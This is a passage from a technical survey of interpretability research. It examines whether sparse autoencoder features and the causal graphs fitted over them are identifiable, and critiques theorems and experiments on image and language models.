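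The remaining check is to move the on/off threshold and fit the model again. As *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) points out, reducing a continuous variable to categories changes the hypothesis that an independence test examines. For a latent class, the change can be dramatic. Suppose three features depend on one graded quantity, with no classes at all. Their strengths are Gaussian, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Applying the three-indicator calculation at three different thresholds gives these results:

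| Threshold | Features on overall | Size of the class | On inside the class | On outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | 84% | 82% | 93% | 43% |
| The mean | 50% | 50% | 79% | 21% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 16% | 18% | 57% | 7% |

Each model fits its data perfectly, and no other two-class model does. But the size of the class depends on the threshold because the class has no natural boundary. If a feature is either on or off, with a clear gap between its low and high strengths, moving the threshold within the gap leaves the class unchanged. Sun and colleagues offer a test that corrects for the effect of thresholds on conditional independence. It assumes that the original variables are Gaussian after a monotone transformation, which is doubtful for strengths with a large spike at zero.

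### What a passed test is worth

A test may fail to reject a wrong model because the sample is too small. If we add a fourth feature of the same kind to the example with the threshold at the mean, the number of features that are on is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, at 20% each. The best two-class model predicts about 19%, 22%, 17%, 22% and 19%. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference in roughly two out of three samples of 1,000 texts, but in only about 15% of samples of 200.

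With enough data, the analyst would reject two classes and try three. Add a fifth feature of the same kind, and consider a model with these classes:

| Size of the class | Rate of every feature in the class |
|---|---|
| 28% | 0.11 |
| 44% | 0.50 |
| 28% | 0.89 |

With unrounded values, this model gives exactly the same distribution of the five features as the graded quantity, so no test on the on/off data could reject it at any sample size. Five features that distinguish all three classes are also enough to make a three-class model unique, by the worst-case rule from the section on latent classes. The analyst would therefore have a perfect fit and a valid proof of uniqueness, even though the three classes do not exist. In principle, adding a sixth feature would make the two distributions differ. But the model gives a probability of 0.1425 that all six features are on, while the true value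 is 0.1429. A test of the full table would need tens of thousands of texts to detect errors this small.

Psychologists know this problem well. Lubke and Neale warned in 2006 that analysts who consider only latent classes may find too many of them when the hidden variable is continuous. The reverse mistake also occurs, since a model with five continuous factors will often fit data from a six-class population well.

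Enough classes can fit any distribution of on/off features, so if the analyst adds classes until every test passes, the passing results are not evidence for the model. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) notes that adding classes also tends to overfit. In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, Suppes and Zanotti treated local independence as the main criterion for a common cause. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, restates their theorem that a common cause satisfying this criterion exists if and only if the observed variables have a joint distribution. SAE features computed on the same inputs always have a joint distribution, so local independence is testable only together with a limit on the number of classes. The analyst should fix that limit before looking at the test results.

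A passed test is more informative if the analyst also reports how often the test rejects data simulated from plausible rivals, such as a graded quantity, a circle or a TopK competition. The simulations should use the same number of texts and the same feature frequencies as the real data. If the test rejects 95% of the datasets simulated from the graded rival, a pass on the real data is good evidence against that rival. If it rejects only 15%, the real data would probably have passed even if the graded rival were true.

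## Using identifiability theorems written for large generative models

Some identifiability theorems start from the process that produced the text or images rather than from a table of features. If such a theorem applied to a trained model, a researcher could argue that the model's representations contain the concepts behind its training data, and that no other set of concepts would explain that data.

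*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to read these theorems. It treats a model as a distribution over concepts and a rule that turns concepts into observations. Recoding the concepts, for example by mixing two of them, is undetectable from the observations if the recoded concepts have a distribution that the theorem allows and another allowed rule turns them into the same observations. Under some technical conditions, the concepts are unique up to recodings that meet both requirements.

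For example, suppose the concepts are independent, each with variance 1, and a linear rule turns them into observations without losing information. After any invertible linear recoding of the concepts, a different linear rule can produce the same observations. Among these recodings, only rotations and reflections keep the concepts uncorrelated with variance 1. If the concepts are Gaussian, they also remain independent after any rotation, so the data cannot determine them. If at most one concept is Gaussian, only reordering and sign changes preserve independence, so the uniqueness comes entirely from the theorem's assumptions.

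### Discrete concepts behind images

In 2024, Lingjing Kong and colleagues proved a theorem that treats the concepts in images as discrete variables arranged in a hierarchy. A dog's breed, for instance, could sit above the shape of its eyes. The lowest concepts and a set of continuous variables for details together generate the image. A concept can have several parents, so the hierarchy need not be a tree.

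The proof has two stages. The first recovers the lowest-level concepts from the image, assuming that the image determines all of them. Continuous details change the image smoothly, while changing a discrete concept makes it jump, so images with different concept values occupy separate regions. The second uses the ranks of probability tables to find hidden variables above these concepts. If two groups of concepts are connected only through a hidden variable with three values, their joint table has rank at most 3.

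This works only if the graph provides enough evidence about each hidden variable. Roughly, each one needs pure children and other neighbors that can take more joint values than it can. The theorem therefore has the same weakness as the pure-child conditions for measurement graphs, but at every level of the hierarchy. The first stage also assumes that the image determines the hidden variables, but a photograph of a dog facing away from the camera doesn't determine the shape of its eyes.

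### Wholes as effects of their parts

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reverses the arrows. Its first version also covers language models. The later version, described here, focuses on continuous visual concepts in image generators and moves the theory for text to an appendix.

In this model, a high-level concept is an effect of its parts, and we see only the combinations of parts that pass a selection. Suppose wheels and frames come in three sizes, and only matching sizes make a bicycle. Among pictures of bicycles, wheel size then predicts frame size perfectly, even if the two were independent before the selection. A latent class model would treat the two sizes as independent within the class "bicycle". A conventional hierarchy would need an extra arrow between wheels and frame.

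The theorem makes four assumptions about the true process:

- The image determines all the concepts.
- The probability densities are smooth enough for the analysis.
- A whole affects its parts in sufficiently varied ways. If it has n parts, some n + 1 values of the whole must change the parts' log density in n linearly independent directions.
- For each part, some set of wholes has that part, and no other, in common.

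The third assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the parts are Gaussian with a fixed spread, and a change in the whole moves their averages along a straight line. All the changes then point in one direction, so the assumption fails if there are two or more parts.

The fourth is the subset condition in another form. It holds for a part exactly when no other part belongs to every whole that the first belongs to. "Fur texture", which belongs to cats and pandas, can be separated from "whiskers", which belongs to cats and seals. But if eyes and mouths each belong only to "face", the condition fails for both. Kong and colleagues call a part that belongs to only one whole a pure parent. Two pure parents of the same whole violate the condition, so the theorem excludes every strict tree in which some whole has two or more parts.

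Under the theorem, a second model has the same concepts as the true process at every level, apart from their order and an invertible change of scale for each, if it generates the same images, satisfies the first two assumptions and gives no concept more parents than it truly has. The proof starts from the caption and works down one level at a time. It uses each concept in the caption to identify the group of visual concepts that it influences. Where these groups overlap in a single concept, that concept is identified individually. The proof then uses the concepts at one level, in place of the caption, to identify those at the next.

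A change of scale can be nonlinear and can move the zero point. So even if the theorem applied perfectly, it would not determine in which images a concept counts as "on".

Kong and colleagues ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. They trained TopK SAEs on its internal features at steps 899, 500 and 100, where a higher number means more noise, and connected the SAE features with a standard algorithm for learning causal graphs. The strongest feature covered 53% of the image at step 899 and 27% at step 100. Switching it off changed the image more at step 899, where the perceptual difference from the original was 0.220, than at step 100, where it was 0.002. Both results support an order from broad to fine concepts.

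The features were also useful for control. On one set of adversarial prompts, a detector found nudity in 98.7% of the original model's images and in 0.66% after the researchers suppressed the relevant features. The paper describes its results as the best on all four benchmarks, but its table shows that other methods had lower rates on two of them. Those methods have no identifiability theorem, so success at removing a concept is weak evidence that the concept is unique.

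The theorem also differs from a TopK SAE in that it restricts how many parents a concept has in the graph, not how many features are active at once. When Kong and colleagues varied k, the graphs were too dense to interpret at one extreme and too sparse to explain the image at the other. They recommend a balance, but the theorem requires a comparison with the true number of parents, which nobody knows.

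### What next-token prediction determines

For language models, part of the answer needs no assumptions about concepts. The last layer turns a context x into a vector f(x), and each possible next token y has a vector of output weights w(y). For any two tokens,

ln [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (w(y) − w(y₀)).

If the vectors have 4,096 entries, and the differences w(y) − w(y₀) are linearly independent for some 4,096 tokens y and a reference token y₀, then the log ratios for these tokens determine f(x). If a second network of the same width gives exactly the same predictions and meets the same condition, its final representations must be a fixed linear transformation of the first network's.

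This leaves lengths and angles undetermined. A stretched copy of the representation supports the same predictions and linear classifiers, but an SAE that minimizes squared error may learn different features from it, because errors in the stretched directions add more to the loss.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, go further and relate the representation to hidden concepts. In their model, discrete concepts c, connected by any DAG, generate both the context and the next token:

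p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c) · p(y | c).

This is a latent class model with two indicators, the context and the next token, in which each combination of concept values is a class. The main result is that, approximately,

f(x) ≈ A · [ln p(c₁ | x), …, ln p(c_ℓ | x)] + b,

where c₁ to c_ℓ are all the combinations, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For every combination c,

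ln p(y | x) = ln p(c | x) + ln p(y | c) − ln p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues average this equation over p(c | y), subtract the same equation for a reference token, and stack the results for enough tokens. The first term gives the linear part, the second gives the constant, and the third is an error that has to be small.

Even if the error is zero, the theorem leaves much undetermined. It refers only to whole combinations, so it holds equally well for any recoding of them. For example, we could replace "dog" and "formal" with "dog" and "same", where "same" is on when "dog" and "formal" are both on or both off. Zhang and colleagues used the measurement graph and the subset condition to rule out most of these recodings, but this theorem has neither.

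The matrix A also can't generally be inverted, because even thirteen binary concepts have 8,192 combinations, twice the number of entries in Llama 2 7B's final representation. Because the model has only two indicators, entirely different latent classes can produce the same distribution, as in the barking and leash example.

To get from combinations to single concepts, Liu and colleagues further argue that when a context makes one combination nearly certain, the concepts become nearly independent given the context, so each has its own direction. But this works for only some codings. Suppose a context makes "dog" and "formal" each 99.9% probable, independently of each other. The probability of neither is then one in a million. The recoded version replaces "formal" with "same", meaning that "dog" and "formal" are both true or both false, so neither becomes "not dog, same". Multiplying the probabilities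 of "not dog" and "same" gives about one in a thousand. The difference barely affects the overall distribution, but the theorem uses logarithms, and the logarithm of the true probability is about twice that of the product. If "dog" and "formal" each have a direction, no linear classifier can read "same".

The error term is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues bound it by roughly 2·TV·|ln ε| + δ. TV measures how much the distribution of concepts differs between two tokens. ε is the total probability of every combination of concepts except the most likely one, given the context and the next token. δ is the most that the choice of token can change the log probability of any combination, given the context. The approximation requires ε and δ to approach zero.

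A small δ is hard to reconcile with informative tokens. Suppose "barks" is 100 times as probable as "purrs" in dog passages, and the reverse in cat passages. Then δ is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. More generally, if δ applies to all contexts and combinations, Bayes' rule implies that the log ratio of two of the chosen tokens can vary by at most 2δ between contexts. Those log ratios determine f(x), so the error bound is always at least half the largest variation the theorem is meant to explain. The exact case (ε = 0) does not avoid the difficulty because it involves logarithms of zero.

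The empirical check of these conditions isn't reassuring either. With 27 concepts as a stand-in for the full set, the product TV·|ln ε| was at most 0.086, but the estimated ε was 0.75, and the theorem requires ε close to zero. With ε = 0.001, the same distances would give products of up to 2.0.

The tests on language models used word pairs for those 27 concepts, such as "actor" and "actress" or "album" and "albums". For each concept, Liu and colleagues computed a direction, the average difference between the paired representations, and trained a linear classifier. Each direction aligned mainly with its own classifier in the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The alignment held up when they repeated the test on Pythia and Llama 2, using half of the pairs to compute the directions, the other half to train the classifiers, and shuffled labels as a baseline.

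This is good evidence that the models represent these 27 concepts linearly at the last layer. It is much weaker evidence for the theorem, because directions and classifiers agree whenever a concept shifts the representation by a roughly constant vector. The test also uses a list of concepts that people chose, so it can't show that the list is the only one possible.

Liu and colleagues then compared SAE features with the classifiers. On Pythia-2.8B, the best-matching features had an average correlation of 0.71 with the classifiers' outputs for a TopK SAE and 0.77 for a new design with an added low-rank penalty. These averages may be too high. The concept "pronoun to possessive" has only eight words (four pairs), and each SAE has 32,768 features. If the features were independent Gaussian noise, about 40 of them would have a correlation above 0.9 with any given target. The reported correlations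 for this concept are between 0.91 and 0.995.

The theory also covers only the last layer, but researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. Liu and colleagues note that linear structure in the middle of a network can weaken or change by the end.

### Identifying less than everything

Two other approaches aim to identify only part of the latent structure. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies observations X = g(Z), where g is an unknown smooth function that never maps two latent vectors to the same observation. A latent variable counts as affecting an observed variable if the corresponding partial derivative of g is nonzero at any point.

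Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ affect X₁, while Z₂ and Z₃ affect X₂. Under the theorem, the data then separate all three latent variables from one another. If a fourth latent variable also affected only X₁, the data might not separate it from Z₁, but they would still separate the two as a group from the rest. If no two latent variables have the same pattern of effects, each group can shrink to a single variable. The overall pattern of effects is also identifiable, up to the order of the latent variables.

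These guarantees do not cover SAEs, for three reasons:

- If X depends linearly on Z, each observed variable has the same derivatives at every point. The theorem requires them to vary in as many independent directions as there are latent variables acting on that observed variable, so a linear decoder fails wherever two features affect one coordinate.
- The latent variables need a positive density everywhere, which rules out codes that contain many exact zeros.
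- There can't be more latent variables than observed ones, which rules out superposition.

A nonlinear replacement for the SAE could avoid the first problem. It would still need the latent variables to differ in which coordinates of the activation they affect. If every latent variable affects every coordinate, all the variables end up in one group.

The experiments are still relevant to SAEs because they compare two kinds of sparsity. Zheng and colleagues added penalties to three image models and tested them on three datasets with known factors such as color and shape. One penalty favored small latent values, as in many SAEs, and the other favored few dependencies between latent and observed variables. The dependency penalty gave the highest average in 16 of 18 comparisons. In one case, a score for how well the model separated the factors rose from 0.484 to 0.575 with the dependency penalty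 and fell to 0.477 with the penalty on latent values. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation among the three training runs.

In 2024, Goutham Rajendran and colleagues showed how to identify only the concepts a researcher has chosen. They treat the latent variables as a continuous vector and a concept as a linear function of it. Suppose a researcher has a general corpus and a second corpus in which passages about dogs are more common. A passage's chance of being included in the second corpus depends only on its value for "dog". For any passage, the ratio of its densities in the two corpora depends only on that value. The unknown function that turns latent variables into text affects both densities equally, so it cancels.

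With enough corpora of this kind, the chosen concepts are identifiable up to simple changes such as rescaling. The number of corpora needed depends on the number of chosen concepts, not the number of latent dimensions. Liu and colleagues object that text is discrete and that the model assumes no information is lost between concepts and text.

This approach is useful for certification because a researcher can estimate the density ratio by training a classifier to tell the two corpora apart, then check whether an SAE feature follows it. The main risk is in the selection of texts. If the dog corpus also contains too many outdoor scenes, the classifier will pick up a mixture of the two concepts.

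### From identifiable concepts to a network's features

A proof that the true concepts are identifiable doesn't imply that a trained network has found them. Except in the last approach, the theorems compare the process that generated the data with a fitted model that reproduces the data's distribution exactly. To apply one to a network, a researcher has to show that the network, or the network together with an SAE, is such a model.

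The exact match requires unlimited data, a large enough network and training that finds the best solution. Liu and colleagues state these assumptions and note that they are standard in such proofs. The latent class models whose predictions differed by only 8 in a million show that a near match is not enough. If ignoring a concept raises the loss by 1 nat (a unit of prediction loss) on one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. Nobody can measure how far a language model is from a perfect match, because that would require knowing the lowest loss any model could achieve on the text.

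Further training makes the match less plausible. Developers usually train language models on human feedback or rewards before deployment, and the models' predictions then need not match the distribution of any corpus.

The network must also have the latent variables that the theorem describes. Stable Diffusion's training does not limit how many parents a concept has. An SAE trained afterwards has a sparse code, but it models the network's activations rather than the images. Squires and Ravikumar point out that even as a model of activations, the usual class of SAEs lacks the guarantee of classical dictionary learning, because it allows two sparse codes to produce the same activation.

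Finally, the true process has to belong to the class of models the theorem covers. Squires and Ravikumar list as an open problem the case where no model in the class fits exactly. This is the normal case for deployed models, so the theorems are more useful for finding specific ways uniqueness could fail than for proving it holds.

| Theorem | What a researcher can check | What remains an assumption |
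|---|---|---|
| Discrete hierarchy (2024) | Whether the fitted graph has enough pure children and neighbors | Each image determines all its concepts |
| Kong and colleagues | Whether any part's wholes include all of another part's wholes | The fitted graph has no more parents per concept than the true one |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the output weights span the whole representation | Context and next token are independent given the concepts |
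| Zheng and colleagues | Whether the fitted derivatives vary enough and the patterns of effects differ | The fitted model has no more dependencies than the true one |
| Chosen concepts (2024) | Whether a feature follows the classifier between corpora | The selection of texts depends only on the chosen concept |

### Is the simplest model the true one?

Two of the theorems assume that the true causal model is the simplest one that can explain the data, a principle Kong and colleagues call causal minimality. They interpret simplicity as few arrows in the graph for images and few states of the discrete concepts for text.

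A preference for fewer arrows is reasonable because a graph that connects every variable to every other can fit any distribution. Without some rule against unnecessary arrows, a graph would be uninformative. Zheng and colleagues note that researchers in causal discovery have relied on related principles for decades, with theoretical and empirical support. Simplicity is also part of the argument for the selection model. If a whole has five parts that must all fit together, the selection model needs five arrows, while a conventional hierarchy may need 15. Five of those run from the whole to its parts, and ten run between the parts.

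Zheng and colleagues also argue that the true process need not be sparse, because sparsity is only a preference during fitting. This is correct in the sense that the sparsest model that fits may still be dense. But their theorem implies that no model that fits has fewer dependencies than the true process, which restricts what the true process can be. The restriction comes from an assumption that genuine dependencies don't cancel out, which they compare to faithfulness.

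An example from Squires and Ravikumar shows how preferring the simpler model can fail. An observed feature is on in half of all cases. In one model, the hidden concept is on in three quarters of cases, and the feature is on in two thirds of those and never otherwise. In the other model, the feature copies the concept. Both models give the feature the same distribution. If the first model generated the data, a researcher who prefers the simpler one will choose the second and misclassify a quarter of all cases.

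Simplicity also depends on what we count. The two dictionaries from the background section, {p, r} with "dog" and "labrador" and {p, q} with "dog other than a labrador", rank differently on three measures:

| Measure | {p, r} | {p, q} |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per 100 texts | 25 | 20 |
| Connections among the two features and barking | 2 | 3 |
| Combinations of the two features that occur | 3 | 3 |

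Standard SAE training uses the first measure. The minimality condition for images is closest to the second measure, and the condition for text is closest to the third, which doesn't distinguish between the two dictionaries.

Even a single measure can give a tie. In the example where barking has two parents, the true graph and the false tree with three hidden variables have the same number of parameters, and each has seven connections. Counting hidden variables would favor the true graph, but a researcher would need a reason to choose that measure before seeing the answer.

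Counting arrows can also hide complexity. The selection model for the five parts has ten fewer arrows because a single function of all five describes how they fit together, and that function can be as complicated as the arrows it replaces.

The minimality principle may also not apply to trained networks at all, because training rewards good predictions and may leave redundant mechanisms in place, like the many sub-networks that Méloux and colleagues found for a single function. A researcher who relies on minimality should therefore state which quantity was minimized and report any rival explanation that fits about as well and is either nearly as small on that measure or smaller on another.

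## Fitting a graph over the features and reading its arrows

A researcher has to get graphs from data before a preference for simple ones can help choose among them. Zhang and colleagues combine their identifiability theorem, described in the section on shared indicators, with a procedure guaranteed to find the right graph given enough data. Two procedures from 2026 work directly on language-model features and handle more variables, but neither has this guarantee.

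### Estimate, resample, discover

Standard algorithms for learning a DAG need a table with a column for each variable, and nobody observes the latent variables. Zhang and colleagues get around this in three stages:

1. Fit the latent-variable model by maximum likelihood, with a penalty that sets weak effects of latent variables on indicators to zero. The remaining effects form the measurement graph. The fit also gives a probability for every combination of latent values.
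2. Draw a table of latent states at random from those probabilities.
3. Run greedy equivalence search (GES), an established algorithm, on that table.

An exact fit in stage 1 would have to sum over all 2^K combinations of K latent variables for every observation. Zhang and colleagues instead update one latent variable at a time by random sampling, which makes the amount of computation proportional to K. The fit can still converge to a local maximum, so they start it from a matrix factorization of the data.

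GES adds connections while they improve a score, then removes any that no longer help. For example, the columns of the table could be dog, labrador and barking, measured over the 1,000 passages from the background section, half of which are about dogs. A connection improves the score if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about ½ ln 1,000, or 3.5, for each parameter it adds. Connecting dog and barking raises the log-likelihood by 148, dog and labrador by 63, and labrador and barking by 16. The search connects dog to barking, then dog to labrador. A third connection would add two parameters without raising the log-likelihood, because labrador and barking are independent given dog. Equivalent graphs get the same score, so GES returns the equivalence class, represented here by two connections without arrowheads.

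The table in stage 2 must not have too many rows. Suppose two latent variables are independent, but a fit to 10,000 observations gives them a correlation of 0.02. In a table of 10,000 rows, connecting them raises the log-likelihood by about 2 but adds a penalty of 4.6, so GES does not connect them. In a table of 100,000 rows, the gain is about 20 and the penalty is 5.8, so GES connects them because of the estimation error. With n rows and N observations, the gain from such errors grows like n/N, while the penalty grows like ln n. The consistency theorem therefore requires n to grow more slowly than N ln N.

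Under that condition, the procedure recovers both the measurement graph and the equivalence class of the latent DAG with probability tending to 1 as N grows. The theorem also assumes that the model is correct and identifiable, that the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate, and that stage 1 finds the best fit. The researcher has to supply the number of latent variables. Zhang and colleagues leave estimating that number to future work.

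### Results, and how small the problems are

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data that met strict identifiability conditions. For the simpler of their two measurement graphs, the table shows the average number of wrong edges over 500 trials with 7,000 observations each. The count includes edges among latent variables and edges from latent variables to indicators.

| Latent variables | Edges in the true graph | Wrong edges, on/off indicators | Wrong edges, Gaussian indicators |
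|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 46 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 10, in a chain | 57 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 10, in a tree | 57 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 13 | 81 | 14.1 | 1.0 |

On/off indicators are the hardest case, and they are also what an analyst gets by reducing SAE features to on or off.

Zhang and colleagues also used response times from a mathematics test, with 620 students, 29 questions and seven skills. The test's designers had specified which skills each question measures, so only the graph among the skills was unknown. In the resulting graph, "knowing", "applying" and "reasoning" lie on a directed path. This is plausible, but there is no true graph to compare it with.

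In their image experiment, two balls on a tray make a seesaw more likely to rise, and when it rises, a fourth ball usually becomes visible. The procedure recovered all three arrows among the four latent variables from 10,000 images, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels. The fourth ball is never visible while the seesaw is down, so some combinations of latent values have probability zero, as "labrador without dog" does. This violates the full-support assumption. The result suggests that the procedure can still work with a strict hierarchy when most indicators respond to at most one latent variable, as most pixels did here, although the theorem does not cover this case.

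The largest of these problems has 13 latent variables and 39 indicators, so its latent distribution has 8,192 probabilities. With 64 latent variables, it would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and an SAE has thousands of features. The procedure is therefore realistic for perhaps a dozen topics with a few dozen features as their indicators.

A researcher who wants a graph over the features can run GES directly on their observed values. But the usual guarantee for GES then requires that no unobserved variable influence two of the features. That assumption is hard to defend because features from one layer all depend on the text and on earlier layers.

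### Causal Concept Graphs and a score that never runs the network

In March 2026, Meherab and colleagues proposed Causal Concept Graphs to find out which features interact during reasoning, and in what order. For each of three reasoning benchmarks, they averaged GPT-2 Medium's layer-12 activations over each of 300 prompts and trained a separate SAE with 256 features on the averages. They then took its 64 most frequently active features and fitted a matrix W of weights by minimizing

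‖C − CW‖² + a penalty on the weights + a penalty on cycles.

C has one row per prompt and one column per feature, so the fit predicts each feature's strength from a weighted sum of the others. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 arrows.

To test the graphs, Meherab and colleagues defined a "causal fidelity score". They set feature i to zero and measured the change in its downstream features, those with W_ij > 0.01. They did this for 20 features with many outgoing arrows and 20 random ones, divided the effects pair by pair, capped each ratio at 10 and averaged the ratios. The score was 5.65 for features chosen from the graph and 1.03 for features chosen at random.

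This looks like an intervention, but the formula shows otherwise. The quantity that changes is column j of CW, the fitted model's prediction for feature j. Setting feature i to zero removes the term c_i W_ij from that prediction and leaves every other term alone. The effect is therefore

Δ_i = (total strength of feature i over all prompts) × (average weight of its outgoing arrows).

A feature with a total strength of 200 and two outgoing arrows of weight 0.1 and 0.3 has an effect score of 40. Computing this score doesn't require running GPT-2, and the score would be the same even if W did not describe the network accurately at all.

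The score also depends heavily on features with no outgoing arrows. Their effect is zero, so the formula divides by 0.001 instead, and the ratio usually hits the cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues report that this happens often, and conclude that the true score would be higher. But if 52% of the random features had no outgoing arrows, and the chosen features had exactly the same effect as the other 48%, the score would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1, or about 5.7.

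The score expected by chance also differs from 1. For example, if half of the features have an effect of 1 and half an effect of 4, the ratio between two randomly drawn effects is 1 half of the time, and 4 or 0.25 a quarter of the time each, which averages 1.56. It is unclear why the reported baseline is 1.032, with the same spread, on all three benchmarks, when each has its own graph.

Two of the paper's other arguments have related problems. Removing the penalty on cycles lowered the score to about 4.2, which Meherab and colleagues take as evidence for a plausible causal order. But each version of the graph was scored against itself, so the comparison can't show which one is closer to the network. They also call the graphs stable across five random seeds, but the spread they report is in the score, and five graphs with no arrow in common could have similar scores.

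The graphs may contain cycles. The cycle penalty ended at about 0.0005, which the paper treats as zero, but a single pair of features with arrows in both directions, each of weight 0.15, would give the same value.

### Arrows that depend on units

With two features and no penalty on the weights, a fit of this kind chooses the direction of an arrow in a simple way. Suppose dog has a mean squared strength of 1, labrador has one of 4, and the cosine between their columns in C is 0.5. The fit can predict only one of the two from the other, and the feature it doesn't predict adds its whole mean square to the error.

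- With dog → labrador, the error is 1 + 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 4.
- With labrador → dog, it is 4 + 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 4.75.

The fit chooses dog → labrador. Multiplying the dog feature's strength by 3 and dividing its direction by 3 leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged, but the error becomes 12 for dog → labrador and 10.75 for labrador → dog, so the arrow reverses. The fitted arrow always points to the feature with the larger mean square. If both features have the same mean square, the errors are equal and the data provide no basis for choosing a direction.

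*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) documents this problem for several methods that fit linear graphs by least squares. The methods performed extremely well on raw simulated data but far worse after every variable was rescaled to the same variance. A trivial baseline that sorts the variables by variance and then runs regressions was competitive on the raw data. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) argues that scale is only part of the explanation. It constructs cases, filling a set of positive volume, in which variance increases along the arrows but least squares still selects a wrong graph. It instead emphasizes the assumption that all variables have equal noise variance. That assumption is no easier to defend for SAE features, since their noise variances depend on the same arbitrary units.

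A quick check is to rescale all features to the same mean square, fit again and count how many arrows reverse.

### Adaptive Graph SAE

Shen and colleagues published the Adaptive Graph SAE in September 2026. Its arrows run from broad features to more specific ones. Many methods judge each possible parent separately, but here whole sets of parents compete. A set can become the parents of a child feature only if it passes four tests:

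- Coverage: when the child is active, all the parents are usually active too.
- Support: the sum of the parents' contributions to the reconstruction resembles the child's contribution.
- Innovation: adding the child to the parents reduces the reconstruction error further, so the child isn't just a copy.
- Comparison: the set's support exceeds that of each of its subsets, and of every rival set of the same size among the candidates, by a fixed margin.

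The method then assigns the parent sets with the most support first and skips any that would create a cycle. The graph guides further training of the dictionary, and the method selects all parent sets again from the revised dictionary. These steps repeat until the graph and the dictionary change little.

One child feature responds to mentions of appellants in court cases. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, forms of the word "appeal", and the parties in a lawsuit. All three parents were active in 442 of the 484 places where the child was active, and in only six places where it was not. Together they predicted the child's contribution with a fit of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the best pair of them and 0.46 for the best alternative set of three.

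Shen and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 24 known features, eight each with zero, one and two parents. It recovered every feature and every parent set, and rejected all 32 decoys, such as features that were merely correlated or were ancestors rather than parents. An earlier hierarchical SAE recovered 23 of the 24 features but only 10 of the parent sets, so recovering the features does not guarantee recovering their parents. The data favored the new method in one respect, because a synthetic child could be active only when all its parents were, the pattern that the coverage test detects.

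On activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the method gave 5,421 of 30,720 features a single parent and 1,670 several parents. Shen and colleagues checked a sample of these relations on new text:

| Test | One parent | Several parents |
|---|---|---|
| The parents still predict the child | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| The child still adds information | 97.0% | 91.9% |
| A language model judges the relation meaningful | 76.9% | 75.0% |

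About 70% of the sampled relations passed all three tests, compared with 41% for a graph fitted afterwards to an ordinary SAE. The first two tests closely resemble the criteria used to select the relations, so the high percentages show mainly that those criteria carry over to new text. The third test is more independent of the criteria, and about a quarter of the relations failed it.

A comparison on a fixed dictionary shows the advantage of judging whole sets more clearly. Of the sets with several parents, 66% passed the prediction test when the researchers chose among whole sets, compared with 35% when they assembled the sets from separately chosen arrows.

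The method trains four dictionaries of different sizes, each of which reconstructs the activation on its own, and 99.7% of the arrows connect features from different dictionaries. Most lead from a smaller dictionary to a larger one, and so relate a coarse description of an activation to a finer description of the same activation. The scarcity of arrows between features of the same dictionary fits the finding from the section on hierarchy that sparse training discourages nested features within one dictionary.

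### Why a stable pair need not be the only one

Shen and colleagues prove that the graph eventually stops changing if the dictionary converges over the cycles and none of the method's decisions is a near tie at the limit. Under these conditions, small changes in the dictionary leave every parent set unchanged. In the Gemma experiment, the last cycle still changed 3.1% of the parent sets, which was within the chosen tolerance.

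The theorem assumes that the dictionary converges, and it concerns one sequence of dictionaries. A different starting point could lead to another dictionary with another graph, and both dictionary-graph pairs could be stable.

The two dictionaries from the background section illustrate this. Suppose p ("dog") and r ("extra movement for a labrador") are perpendicular and equally long.

- In {p, r}, the dog feature is active whenever the labrador feature is, so coverage is perfect. But the support score is 1 − ‖r − p‖² / ‖r‖² = −1, and the method requires a positive score. It draws no arrow.
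- In {p, q}, with q = p + r, the two features are never active together. Coverage is zero, and again the method draws no arrow.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, and neither has arrows between its features. If the sparsity limit allows both, the next cycle leaves each one unchanged. The method then has at least two stable outcomes for the same activations, and "dog" means something different in each.

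Because of the support score, the method also misses the relation between dogs and labradors in {p, r}, even though {p, r} separates the two concepts most cleanly. If parent and child are equally strong, the method can find a single parent only when the cosine between their directions is above 0.5, so the child's direction has to retain part of the parent's.

### Spurious parents

The simplest way to find a parent is to look for a feature that is nearly always active when the child is. This fails for very common features. If a feature for ordinary punctuation is active on 92% of texts, it will also be active on about 92% of the texts that activate any unrelated feature. A 90% threshold would then make it the parent of almost every other feature. A researcher should therefore compare the candidate parent's activation rate on the child's texts with its rate on all texts. The dog feature, for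 example, is active on 100% of the texts that activate the labrador feature and on 20% of all texts.

*Tree SAE* gives an example of this. A parent feature had high coverage of ten others, but their directions had little in common with the concept the parent was supposed to represent. Adding a reconstruction condition removed the false children.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues studied the problem in SAEs trained on images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). For most SAE designs, they built graphs from the probability that one feature is active given that another is, after removing features with too many connections. They checked whether children were more specific than their parents, whether siblings resembled one another, and whether the strengths of parents and children rose together.

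Ordinary TopK SAEs did well on the first two checks, but even when a parent and child were both active, stronger activation in the child often went with weaker activation in the parent. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. In an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, the features were active together as intended, but children were almost never more specific than their parents.

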